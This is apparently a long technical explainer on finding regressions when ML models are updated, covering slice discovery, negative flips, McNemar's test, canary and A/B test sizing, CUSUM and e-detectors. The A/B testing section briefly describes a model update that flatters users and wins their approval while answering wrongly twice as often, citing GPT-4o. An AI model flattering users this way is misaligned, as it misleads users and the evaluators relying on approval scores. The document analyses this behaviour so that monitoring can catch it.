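Slice discovery is an automatic search for groups of cases on which a model does badly. Early methods combined recorded properties such as age or nationality, so they worked only if someone had recorded the right ones. For example, some X-ray models learned to recognize a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, so they often missed collapsed lungs in patients who had no drain yet. Hospitals may not record whether a drain is visible in the image, so these early methods could miss that group.

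In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tackled this in three steps. First, they used another model, such as CLIP, to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. CLIP also places text in the same space, so a picture of a dog lands near the word "dog".

The second step sorts the cases into clusters. For a case with embedding $z$, correct label $y$ and predicted label $\hat y$, the fit to cluster $S_j$ is proportional to

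$$P(S_j)\,P(z\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

A small $\gamma$ groups images that look alike, while a large $\gamma$ groups cases with the same kind of mistake, such as false alarms, even if they have little else in common.

In the last step, Domino describes each cluster. It averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Without the subtraction, every cluster of bird photographs would get the description "bird".

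Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, medical images and brain recordings, each with a known slice on which a real or simulated classifier did badly. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but missed nearly two-thirds. It named the slice exactly in 35% of the settings. Its developers warned that slice-finding tools could give people a false sense of security.

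Later work has tried to improve on this. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that Domino's descriptions may not reflect why the classifier failed, because they come from an outside model. It instead uses classifiers that make decisions through human-readable concepts. For language models, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has people label a limited number of cases to guide the search, and tests this on toxicity detection. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for fine-grained differences in performance between two language models. Comparing models in this way is closer to regression testing, because a slice on which both versions do equally badly is not a regression.

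### Do discovered slices lead people to the right conclusion?

Someone still has to look at a discovered slice and work out what its cases have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe the kind of image on which an object detector did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers collected images that matched each description, and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

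The descriptions of slices from Domino were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot, another discovery method, and 35% for random collections of the model's mistakes. Of the two methods, only Domino did better than the random collections by a statistically significant margin. These figures exclude about a quarter of the 180 descriptions because the researchers found too few images that matched them.

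A slice that looked coherent was no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 displayed images fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the discovered slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the failures within a group. For example, a slice may consist of snowy photographs on which the model failed, even though it handles most snowy photographs well. Three students looked at each slice, and for 75% of the discovered slices, at least one gave a description that differed in meaning from the others. A description is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests it on new cases.

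Discovery can still find problems that recorded properties miss. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from applying a version of Domino to medical images. "Hidden stratification" means that the data contain important subgroups that nobody has labelled. In a controlled test, the researchers added two kinds of artificial mark to chest X-rays and treated only one as known. The discovered groups revealed larger performance gaps caused by the other mark, which scoring the images by the known mark missed.

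On real chest X-rays, slice discovery found clusters with less than 60% accuracy, although most clusters were around 90%. No group defined by one of the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other illnesses, had accuracy that low. The researchers formed the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, which protects against the exaggeration that Repantis and colleagues observed.

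In the most striking result, the model's accuracy was only 5% on a group of 738 skin lesions, 17 of them malignant. The model must have classified at least 680 harmless lesions as malignant. But the clustering uses the model's predictions, so it may have gathered false alarms into one group. When malignant lesions are rare, most positive predictions are wrong even for a fairly good model, so a cluster of positive predictions will have low accuracy. To learn whether these lesions share a visual feature that confuses the model, one would have to define the group by that feature alone and measure the model's accuracy on it again.

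*SubROC* (2025) offers a stricter procedure for recorded properties. It searches for subgroups in one part of the data, then compares each with 1,000 random subsets of the other part that have the same size and class balance, and corrects for the number of tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also corrects for the number of tests, using the Bonferroni method, when it compares predefined and discovered subgroups with the remaining patients.

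### Which subgroups decay, and why

Singh and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT to find subgroups for which a model performs worse in a new setting. SHIFT compares one model's performance across settings, but engineers could use a similar approach to compare two versions of a model.

An expert first chooses the smallest subgroup that matters and a tolerance $\tau$. SHIFT then tests separately for harm from different cases and from a different relation between cases and outcomes. For a change in the relation, the starting assumption is that every sufficiently large subgroup $G$ satisfies

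$$M_{\text{new}}(Z_1-Z_0\mid G)\le\tau,$$

where the left side is the average rise in expected loss among the new cases in $G$. Nobody could test every possible subgroup, so SHIFT splits the data. With one part, it learns to predict the rise in loss for each case, and it takes the cases with a predicted rise above $\tau$ as its candidate subgroup. It tests that candidate on the other part. This avoids a correction for all the subgroups it might have chosen, but a poor candidate can cause it to miss real damage.

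If SHIFT finds a damaged subgroup, it looks for variables that could explain the damage. For each variable or group of variables, it estimates the effect of a shift in those variables alone and tests whether this effect leaves more than $\tau$ of the loss unexplained in any subgroup. It then lists the explanations that the data do not rule out, which may include wrong ones when there is little data.

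One experiment used a model trained on Nebraska census data to predict who has public health insurance. In Louisiana, its accuracy was 13.7 points lower overall and 19.4 points lower in a subgroup with about half of the people. SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. Retraining the whole model raised its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people by their chance of being insured, from 69.2 to 73.0, but made it worse for another subgroup, where the AUC was 41.8. Updating the model only for the subgroup that SHIFT had found, using the demographic variables, gave an AUC of 74.8 overall and 66.4 in the subgroup harmed by full retraining. The difference in that harmed subgroup is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two AUCs overlap.

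The other experiment moved a model for predicting hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 42% of the patients. SHIFT highlighted the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that this variable had been extracted differently from the two hospitals' data. Once they corrected this, the test for harm from different cases was no longer significant.

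These subgroups were far larger than 2% of the cases, and smaller ones are harder to find. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected a damaged subgroup 94% of the time when the cases had changed, but only 56% of the time when the relation had changed. SHIFT needs only the model's outputs, and Singh and colleagues have released it as free software.

### What slices miss

A regression may affect only cases that combine two properties. Suppose 10% of test cases are in Portuguese, 20% are long, and 2% are both. If accuracy on long Portuguese requests falls from 90% to 80%, it falls by 2 points on the Portuguese slice and 1 point on the long slice. With 5,000 cases per version, these drops are about 1 and 0.7 standard errors, so neither would stand out. Adding a slice for every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten properties with four values each give 720 pairs and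 7,680 triples, and each triple would have 78 cases on average.

Slices also can't reveal a decline in a quality that nobody measures. Dividing OpenAI's required tests by language or topic would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, because none of those tests measured it.

Finally, a small loss spread across all slices can leave each one looking normal. If accuracy falls by half a point everywhere, a slice of 100 cases loses half a correct answer on average, about an eighth of a standard error. The aggregate is more sensitive to such a loss, so the release rule should include it. But even with 5,000 cases per version, the fall is only 0.8 of a standard error. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 58,000 cases per version if the two versions answered separate samples, and usually fewer if both answered the same ones.

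## What does comparing the old and new versions case by case reveal?

When both versions answer the same test cases, a team can compare them answer by answer as well as score by score. This separates the negative flips described earlier, where a right answer becomes wrong, from positive flips, where a wrong answer becomes right. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 2,000 cases from 85.0% to 85.2%:

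| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,600 | 100 |
| Old version wrong | 104 | 196 |

The update gained four answers overall by repairing 104 and breaking 100.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate, the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases. Here it is 5.0%. Other researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 5.9%. On a hard test the second figure can be more than twice the first, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

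If a slice of 100 cases has 4 positive flips (wrong to right) and 22 negative flips (right to wrong), its accuracy falls by 18 points. Overall accuracy can still rise if the other 1,900 cases have 100 positive and 78 negative flips, because their net gain of 22 answers outweighs the slice's net loss of 18. Scoring the slice separately would also expose the fall, but a list of flips lets engineers read the 22 cases that broke.

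Whether an update with 100 negative flips is acceptable depends on how much harm they do. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, argue that a new error often does more harm than a repair does good, because people learn when they can trust a system. Better results for other users do little for someone whose photo search has stopped working. The update with 100 negative flips does net harm if a negative flip does more than 1.04 times as much harm as a positive flip does good.

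Träuble and colleagues turn this into a rule for updating stored predictions. The program replaces an old label only if the new one is more likely to be right by a factor larger than the ratio of a negative flip's harm to a positive flip's benefit. If that ratio is ten, a new label with an 80% chance of being right would not replace an old one with a 10% chance, because it is only eight times as likely to be right.

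### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician McNemar published a test that uses only the cases that changed. Cases that both versions got right, or both got wrong, give no evidence about which version is more accurate. If the two are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be positive as negative, like a coin toss. With $b$ negative and $c$ positive flips, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

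McNemar's test compares the number of cases that only the old version got right with the number that only the new version got right. Its statistic is the squared difference between these two counts divided by their sum. When there is no real difference between the versions, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For the whole test set it is 4²/204, or 0.08, so there is no sign of a net change. For the slice it is 18²/26, or 12.5, which is well above 3.84.

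With only 26 flips, an exact calculation is safer. The chance of at least 22 heads in 26 tosses of a fair coin is 0.00027. If the team had divided the test into 20 slices of 100, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0025, and the slice would easily count as a regression. With 200 overlapping slices, the threshold would be 0.00025, and even an 18-point fall would narrowly fail to count.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use the exact version to check language models after changes meant to make them cheaper to run. Their method for testing the worst of several separate benchmarks would also work for slices that don't overlap. A program replaces the real flips in every slice with coin tosses, records the most extreme slice, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulations whose worst slice is at least as extreme as the real worst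 slice.

McNemar's test can only detect a net change in accuracy. An update that breaks 500 answers and repairs 500 others gives a statistic of zero, so a team should report the number of negative flips alongside the test result.

### Why pairing reduces noise

Testing both versions on the same questions cancels much of the random variation in question difficulty. How much this helps depends on how many answers change between right and wrong from one version to the other.

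If both versions have accuracy $a$ and a share $f$ of the cases flip, the variance of the difference on $n$ cases is

$$\text{separate samples: }\frac{2a(1-a)}{n},\qquad\text{same cases: }\frac{f}{n}.$$

In the example, $2a(1-a)$ is 0.255 and $f$ is 0.102. The standard error is 1.13 points with separate samples and 0.71 points with pairing. Separate samples would therefore need 2.5 times as many cases, or 5,000 per version, to be as precise.

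A team needs about $7.85\,f/\delta^2$ cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold, where $f$ is the fraction of answers that flip. For the half-point fall from 90% described earlier, pairing reduces the 58,000 cases per version to about 31,000 if 10% of the answers flip, and to about 6,300 if 2% do. The team can't know $f$ before running the new version, but an earlier update may give a rough guide. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) works out sample sizes for McNemar's test and notes that a benchmark can measure the right thing and still be too small.

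Kübler and colleagues show how much pairing can help. They ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,282 questions, before and after reducing the precision of part of its working memory. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points. If the two versions had been tested on separate samples of questions, this drop would be about 1.8 standard errors, which is inconclusive. When their results were paired question by question, it was more than four.

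They also report detecting a fall of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model. That evidence is weaker, because the p-value was 0.025 and the study made 17 such comparisons. Even if none of the models had changed, there would be roughly a one in three chance of at least one p-value that low.

### How common are negative flips?

Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause about 5.2% negative flips (images the old classifier got right and the new one gets wrong) with no change in accuracy. Replacing a much older, less accurate classifier with one of these still caused about 3% negative flips.

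Positive-congruent training tries to reduce errors and negative flips together. Its main method, focal distillation, penalizes the new model during training when its outputs differ from the old model's, with six times the weight on cases the old model got right. For two versions of a smaller classifier, this penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% but raised the new model's error rate by 0.2 percentage points. Combining the outputs of 16 models cut the flip rate to 1.70% but took about 16 times as much computation.

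Language models show the same pattern. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 for the same multiple-choice task. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers were negative flips, which Llama 1 got right and Llama 2 got wrong. Their method trains a small add-on that pulls the new model towards the old one wherever the new model's prediction is wrong. This cut negative flips by about 40%.

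Some of that improvement came from accuracy rising to 79.5%, since a model that makes fewer errors also has fewer negative flips. Yan and colleagues suggest correcting for this by dividing the flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. This ratio fell from 52% to 41%, a reduction of about a fifth. MUSCLE helped little where the new model was already much better than the old one, and in one case it slightly increased negative flips.

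*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people or other models prefer. After one common method, PPO, the average over six academic benchmarks rose from 60.5 to 60.7, while the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.9 to 34.6. After another, DPO, the mathematics score fell to 5.5. The paper's own method adds a penalty only on cases where the new model appears to do worse than the old one. With this penalty, the mathematics score stayed at 39.0 under PPO but still fell to 24.7 under DPO.

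More recent results suggest that the problem persists. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, by 2.1 points. But the new model gave wrong answers to 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly, which is 29% of those questions and 12% of all the questions. On GSM8K, only 31 of 1,196 correct answers became wrong after the same update.

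Guessing is one likely reason for the difference. The old model got only about 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and some of those answers were probably lucky. A high flip rate on a hard multiple-choice test may therefore overstate how much reliable ability a model lost in an update. The models were also fairly small, so the rates may not apply to much larger ones.

If an operator could predict negative flips, it could send those requests to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried to predict them with several signals, such as the new model's confidence and how far its word probabilities had moved. No signal worked best on every task. They then sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model in three test settings, and accuracy clearly improved in only one, by 1.8 points. That test has 164 programming problems, so the gain was about three problems. Sheng and Lu had also chosen the signal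 after seeing the results.

Researchers are still working on ways to prevent negative flips. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) averaged the old and new weights of small text classifiers, which reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the gain in accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers whose old categories become harder to separate as they learn new ones. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits negative flips while teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions.

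### Which flips are real?

A language model's answers can flip even when nobody has updated the model. Kübler and colleagues reran one model with the same weights, sometimes on different hardware or serving software. They always took the most probable token, which should make the answers repeatable, but rounding differences still flipped the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions. On a test of 2,000 cases that would be 26 to 56 flips, far fewer than the 204 in the example.

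Random sampling of outputs also causes many negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time both before and after an update. If each version tries once, the chance of a negative flip is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. A team should therefore run the old version twice on the same cases and use the flip rate between the two runs as a baseline.

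Running each case several times gives an estimated success rate instead of a single pass or fail. If the old version solves a problem nine times out of ten and the new one five times out of ten, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so even ten attempts per version are barely enough to show that a single problem has regressed. Repetition is more useful for a group of cases chosen in advance, where the team can average over many cases, or for retesting cases whose results have already changed between versions.

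Comparing versions case by case can also help shorten later tests. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness, and the score on 5,604 of them never changed. Dropping these stable questions roughly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. However, a software fault may break answers that used to be completely reliable, and the shortened test would miss those failures. A team that shortens its test should therefore keep a random sample of the stable questions.

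### Comparing open-ended answers

Summaries and advice are rarely simply right or wrong, so Echterhoff and colleagues score each answer for similarity to a reference text and subtract the old score from the new one. When they compared summaries from Llama 1 and Llama 2, the average score barely changed, yet 49% of the summaries scored lower. Two equally good models would produce about the same result, because any drop, however small, counts as a negative flip. A team can count only drops above a minimum size, and should also report the average size of the drops.

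For such scores, Kübler and colleagues replace McNemar's test with a permutation test. The usual paired version randomly swaps the old and new scores within each case, many times, to estimate how large an average difference arises by chance.

Similarity to a reference is a crude measure of quality, so teams often have another model judge the answers. Zhu and colleagues used three automated judges to evaluate the same DPO update:

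| Judge | New answer worse | New answer better |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 55.9% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.9% | 35.4% |

Two judges scored the update as a net loss, and the third scored it as a net gain. The judges also counted different numbers of flips, partly because the reward model rarely scored two answers as equal and Llama 3 often did. Ties don't explain why the judges disagreed about whether the update was a net loss or a net gain. Newer judges are probably more accurate, but a team still has to check them against people's ratings.

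Random errors by a judge weaken the evidence. Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong and is mistaken 10% of the time, whichever version wrote the answer. In the slice with 22 negative and 4 positive flips, it would report about 25 and 10, and the McNemar statistic would fall from 12.5 to about 6. Adding cases can make up for random errors but not for a systematic bias, such as favoring longer answers when the update has made answers longer. People should therefore review a sample of the flips in both directions.

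Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler check that ignores the content of the answers and measures how often two versions choose different outcomes for the same request, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. The check picks out cases for inspection and does not require known correct answers, but it misses cases where both versions answer and only the new answer is wrong.

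### Canary releases and A/B tests

In a canary release or an A/B test, each request normally goes to only one version, so the comparison loses the benefit of pairing. Take the 2% slice whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% threshold, each arm (the group of requests sent to one version) needs

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.2)}{0.1^2}\approx196$$

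requests from the slice. Since the slice makes up 2% of traffic, that means about 9,800 requests per arm. If each arm takes 1% of traffic, the service has to receive about 980,000 requests in total. Other arrangements change the figure considerably:

| Arrangement | Total requests to the service |
|---|---|
| Each arm takes 1% of traffic | 980,000 |
| Each arm takes 10% of traffic | 98,000 |
| The new version takes 1% and the other 99% serves as the comparison | 630,000 |
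| Each arm takes 1%, but only one request in 20 gets a label | 19.6 million |

These figures are based on treating requests as independent. If each user sends 20 requests and the outcomes for the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs about 2.9 times as many requests.

A canary release detects severe faults much sooner than mild ones. If accuracy on the slice fell to 50%, about 17 slice requests per arm would be enough to detect the drop. If it fell to 80%, the new version would cause about 20 extra failures in the slice before the test had enough data, whatever share of traffic it received. A smaller canary spreads those failures over a longer period, which gives engineers more time to react but delays the result.

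An operator can compare both versions on the same live requests by copying each request to the new version and showing users only the old version's answers. If 12% of the slice's answers were negative flips and 2% were positive, about 110 pairs would be enough to detect the drop in accuracy. But this method can't show how users would react to the new version's answers or how a conversation would continue after them.

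More traffic helps only if the test measures the quality that has declined. Suppose an update lowers the share of correct answers from 90% to 80% and also makes the model more flattering. Users approve of 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, because they often don't notice the error, and flattery raises both rates by 3 points. The drop in accuracy alone would lower approval from 59% to 58%, but with the added flattery it rises to 61%.

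With a million requests per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 points. The test would show almost beyond doubt that users prefer the new version, even though it is wrong twice as often. More traffic would not change that result. The A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness.

The random assignment of users is still useful because an operator can sample conversations from both arms and have experts score them for accuracy and flattery without knowing which version produced them. Some harms appear only after the test has ended, for example when a user acts on bad business advice, so the operator may have to follow both groups for longer.

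## How does change detection on live data work, and how soon does it raise an alarm?

After a full release, engineers want to check results as they come in, so that they can act as soon as quality falls. In an A/B test, the team normally checks the result only once, after collecting a planned number of requests. Statisticians developed change detection for repeated checking. Its methods monitor a stream of data and raise an alarm when the stream's behaviour seems to have changed. The basic methods assume that every request is labelled immediately, which is true of few live systems.

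### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm 5% of the time. A team that runs one on fresh data every day can expect a false alarm about every 20 days, and the chance of at least one in 30 days is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Tests that reuse earlier data are correlated, so false alarms build up more slowly. But Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test repeated on an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model is stable.

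*Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common kind of monitor on systems where one language model grades another's answers. The monitor compares recent scores with a baseline and repeats the test after every new observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. In runs where a change did occur, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other, so the monitor's apparent speed was misleading.

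The Bonferroni correction is a poor remedy because the number of tests has no limit. A team could assign half of its allowed false-alarm probability to the first test, a quarter to the second, and so on, but the twentieth test would get only about a millionth. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022) and found that their estimates stopped getting more precise as data came in. Shrinking the shares more slowly worked better but still wasted data, because the correction doesn't account for how much successive tests overlap.

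### CUSUM

The classic alternative is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Take the slice whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, so that its error rate rises from 10% to 20%. Each result adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is at the new rate than at the old one:

$$z_{\text{wrong}}=\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}=0.69,\qquad z_{\text{right}}=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9}=-0.12.$$

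The total starts at zero, and the program never lets it fall below zero:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t).$$

An alarm goes off when $C_t$ passes a threshold $h$. Here are eight cases from the slice:

| Case | Answer | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wrong | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Right | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Right | −0.12 | 0.46 |
| 5 | Wrong | +0.69 | 1.15 |
| 6 | Wrong | +0.69 | 1.84 |
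| 7 | Right | −0.12 | 1.73 |
| 8 | Wrong | +0.69 | 2.42 |

With a threshold of 2, the alarm would go off at case 8. Real monitors use much higher thresholds because four errors in eight cases can easily happen by chance.

The floor at zero matters because nobody knows when a change will come. Without it, a month of good answers would push the total far below zero, and after a later regression the total would have to climb all the way back before the alarm could go off.

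CUSUM takes few computing resources because the program stores only the current total. Wang and Xie (2022) explain in *Sequential change-point detection* that it also detects a change as quickly as any method can, in a worst-case sense, if the team knows the exact distribution of results before and after the change. However, the distribution after a regression is usually unknown. In this example, the total tends to rise only if the error rate is above about 14.5%, so an increase from 10% to 13% could go unnoticed for a long time. Teams can run several CUSUMs at once, each designed for a different size of change, or estimate the new error rate as data come in.

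### Average run length and detection delay

The threshold controls two quantities. The average run length is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Raising the threshold increases both, but the average run length grows much faster.

*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives a simple rule: a threshold of $h$ guarantees an average run length of at least $e^h$. For a run length of $\gamma$, a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is therefore enough. After the change, the total rises by an average of $D$ per observation, where $D$ is the information that one observation gives about the change (its Kullback–Leibler divergence). The average delay is then roughly

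$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}.$$

For very long run lengths, this is also the shortest delay any method can achieve. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, going from a run length of one million to one billion makes false alarms much rarer but the delay only 50% longer.

The information per observation has a much larger effect. If accuracy falls by $\delta$ from a starting value $a$, treating the results as approximately Gaussian (bell-shaped) gives

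$$D\approx\frac{\delta^2}{2a(1-a)},$$

so a fall half as large takes four times as long to detect. By contrast, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point at which a language model starts making things up. It estimates that its signals carry about 3.5 units of information per token. That is as much as about 63 labelled answers from the slice in the running example.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a company that runs open-weight models for customers, and used to give good answers, gets worse. Its threshold is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. By the simple rule, that guarantees an average of only 100 labelled answers between false alarms, although the actual average may be higher.

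### The delay in the running example

Suppose a team wants an average run length of one million observations, so $\ln\gamma=13.8$. It could watch the aggregate, which falls from 90% to 89.8%, or the slice itself, which holds 2% of requests:

| | Aggregate monitor | Slice monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 0.2 points | 10 points |
| Information per observation | 0.000022 | 0.056 |
| Observations before the alarm | 620,000 | 250 slice cases |
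| Requests to the service before the alarm | 620,000 | 12,400 |
| Extra wrong answers before the alarm | 1,240 | 25 |

For a service that labels 100,000 requests a day, the aggregate monitor takes about six days and the slice monitor about three hours.

The slice monitor is 50 times as fast as the aggregate monitor because the slice makes up 2% of requests. If the slice's share is $w$ and its accuracy falls by $\delta$, aggregate accuracy falls by $w\delta$. Each request then provides $w^2$ times as much information as a slice case, so the aggregate monitor needs $1/w^2$ times as many observations. The slice monitor gets one case per $1/w$ requests on average, which reduces its advantage to a factor of $1/w$.

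These figures are approximate. With the exact probabilities of right and wrong answers instead of the Gaussian approximation, the slice monitor needs about 310 cases, or 15,600 requests. The simple threshold is also stricter than necessary, especially for the aggregate, where false alarms would be tens of billions of requests apart. If the team tuned both thresholds so that false alarms actually occurred about once per million requests, a standard approximation would give delays of about 104,000 requests for the aggregate monitor and 5,400 for the slice monitor, which would still be about 19 times as fast.

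If gains elsewhere cancel the loss, $D$ is zero for the aggregate monitor, so any alarm it raises is accidental.

The aggregate monitor is still worth running because it would detect the earlier example of a half-point fall across all slices after about 100,000 requests, while a monitor on a 2% slice would need about five million.

Every added monitor increases the number of false alarms. If a monitor covers 2% of requests and averages one million cases between false alarms, it will raise a false alarm about once every 50 million requests. With 200 such monitors, the team could get one every 250,000 requests. When slices overlap, a single chance run of errors may set off several monitors at once.

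To restore an overall average of one million requests between false alarms, each slice's average must rise to four million cases. This increases the detection delay only from about 250 slice cases to 275. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) describes a way to set up such monitors automatically. A program identifies subgroups during training, then tests each one separately for changes in performance after deployment.

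### Harmful and benign shifts

Many monitors test for any change in the data, but some changes do no harm. An image classifier may start receiving slightly blurred photographs and still label them correctly. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore designed a test that raises an alarm only if the model's risk (its average loss) has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

Their test relies on a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at a single time chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after each observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Engineers can therefore check the intervals as often as they like without lowering that 95% chance.

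Before release, the team scores the model on labelled cases and computes an upper confidence bound $U$ on its original risk. After release, it uses a confidence sequence to update a lower bound $L_t$ on the live risk. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the alarm goes off when

$$L_t>U+\varepsilon.$$

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 5%.

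This caution makes the test slower. In one simulation with 1,000 cases from before the shift, $U$ was about 2.5 points above the measured risk. If the same margin applied to the running example's slice and the tolerance were 5 points, the lower bound on the live error rate would have to exceed 17.5%. With a true error rate of 20%, even an ordinary one-off bound would need about 1,000 slice cases to exceed that level, and a confidence sequence needs more. CUSUM is faster partly because it doesn't require evidence that the loss exceeds a tolerance.

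Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a small neural network they had trained on clean images of handwritten digits. They fed it batches of 50 images, either clean or altered, and looked for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Over 50 runs for each kind of image, only the "translate" alteration, which shifts and distorts the digits, was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. Motion blur and zigzag lines were less harmful.

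In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the set was supposed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. The researchers added three levels of fog and allowed a drop of 5 percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently caused a larger drop.

Another method looks for any departure from independent data with a constant distribution. In tests, it reacted similarly to a slow, harmless drift and to a slow drift that greatly increased errors. It also missed a harmful shift that was present from the start, because the distribution didn't change after that.

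The test averages the live risk from the start of the stream, so it can be slow to detect a change that comes late in a long stream. Suppose the error rate stays at 10% for 100,000 cases and then jumps to 20%. The average takes another 100,000 cases to reach 15%. One solution is to start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. If each test has a chance of at most $\delta$ of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length of the whole procedure is at least $1/\delta$.

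Netflix has used tests that allow continuous monitoring on canary releases. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that these tests caught bugs and performance regressions and could stop a bad release automatically. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapt risk monitoring to streams with few human labels.

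### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a general method that restarts at every observation and doesn't require the team to know any distributions. The method is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Suppose a team considers error rates up to 10% acceptable. Before each case, a new gambler arrives with one dollar and joins the others in betting that the error rate is higher. A wrong answer multiplies everyone's money by 1.9, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.9. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the gamblers can't expect a profit. If $L_t$ is the multiplier for case $t$, their total money is

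$$M_t=L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0.$$

After $t$ cases the gamblers have brought in $t$ dollars, so if the error rate has stayed acceptable, their expected total is at most $t$. This remains true if someone uses the data to decide when to stop. For any such stopping time $\tau$,

$$E[M_\tau]\le E[\tau].$$

An e-detector is any non-negative running total for which the expected number of cases before a false alarm is at least as large as the alarm threshold. For example, if the alarm goes off when the total reaches one million, the expected number of cases before a false alarm is at least one million.

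If the error rate rises to 20%, the logarithm of the money held by a gambler who arrives at that moment grows by about 0.044 per case on average. The gambler needs roughly 310 cases to reach a million dollars, about as many as CUSUM needs.

The guarantee requires much weaker assumptions than CUSUM's. The error rate can vary, and results can depend on earlier ones, as long as the chance of an error given everything so far never exceeds 10%. The same bets work for graded scores between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. The size of a bet affects how quickly the method detects a change of a given size, so Shin and colleagues combine bets of several sizes.

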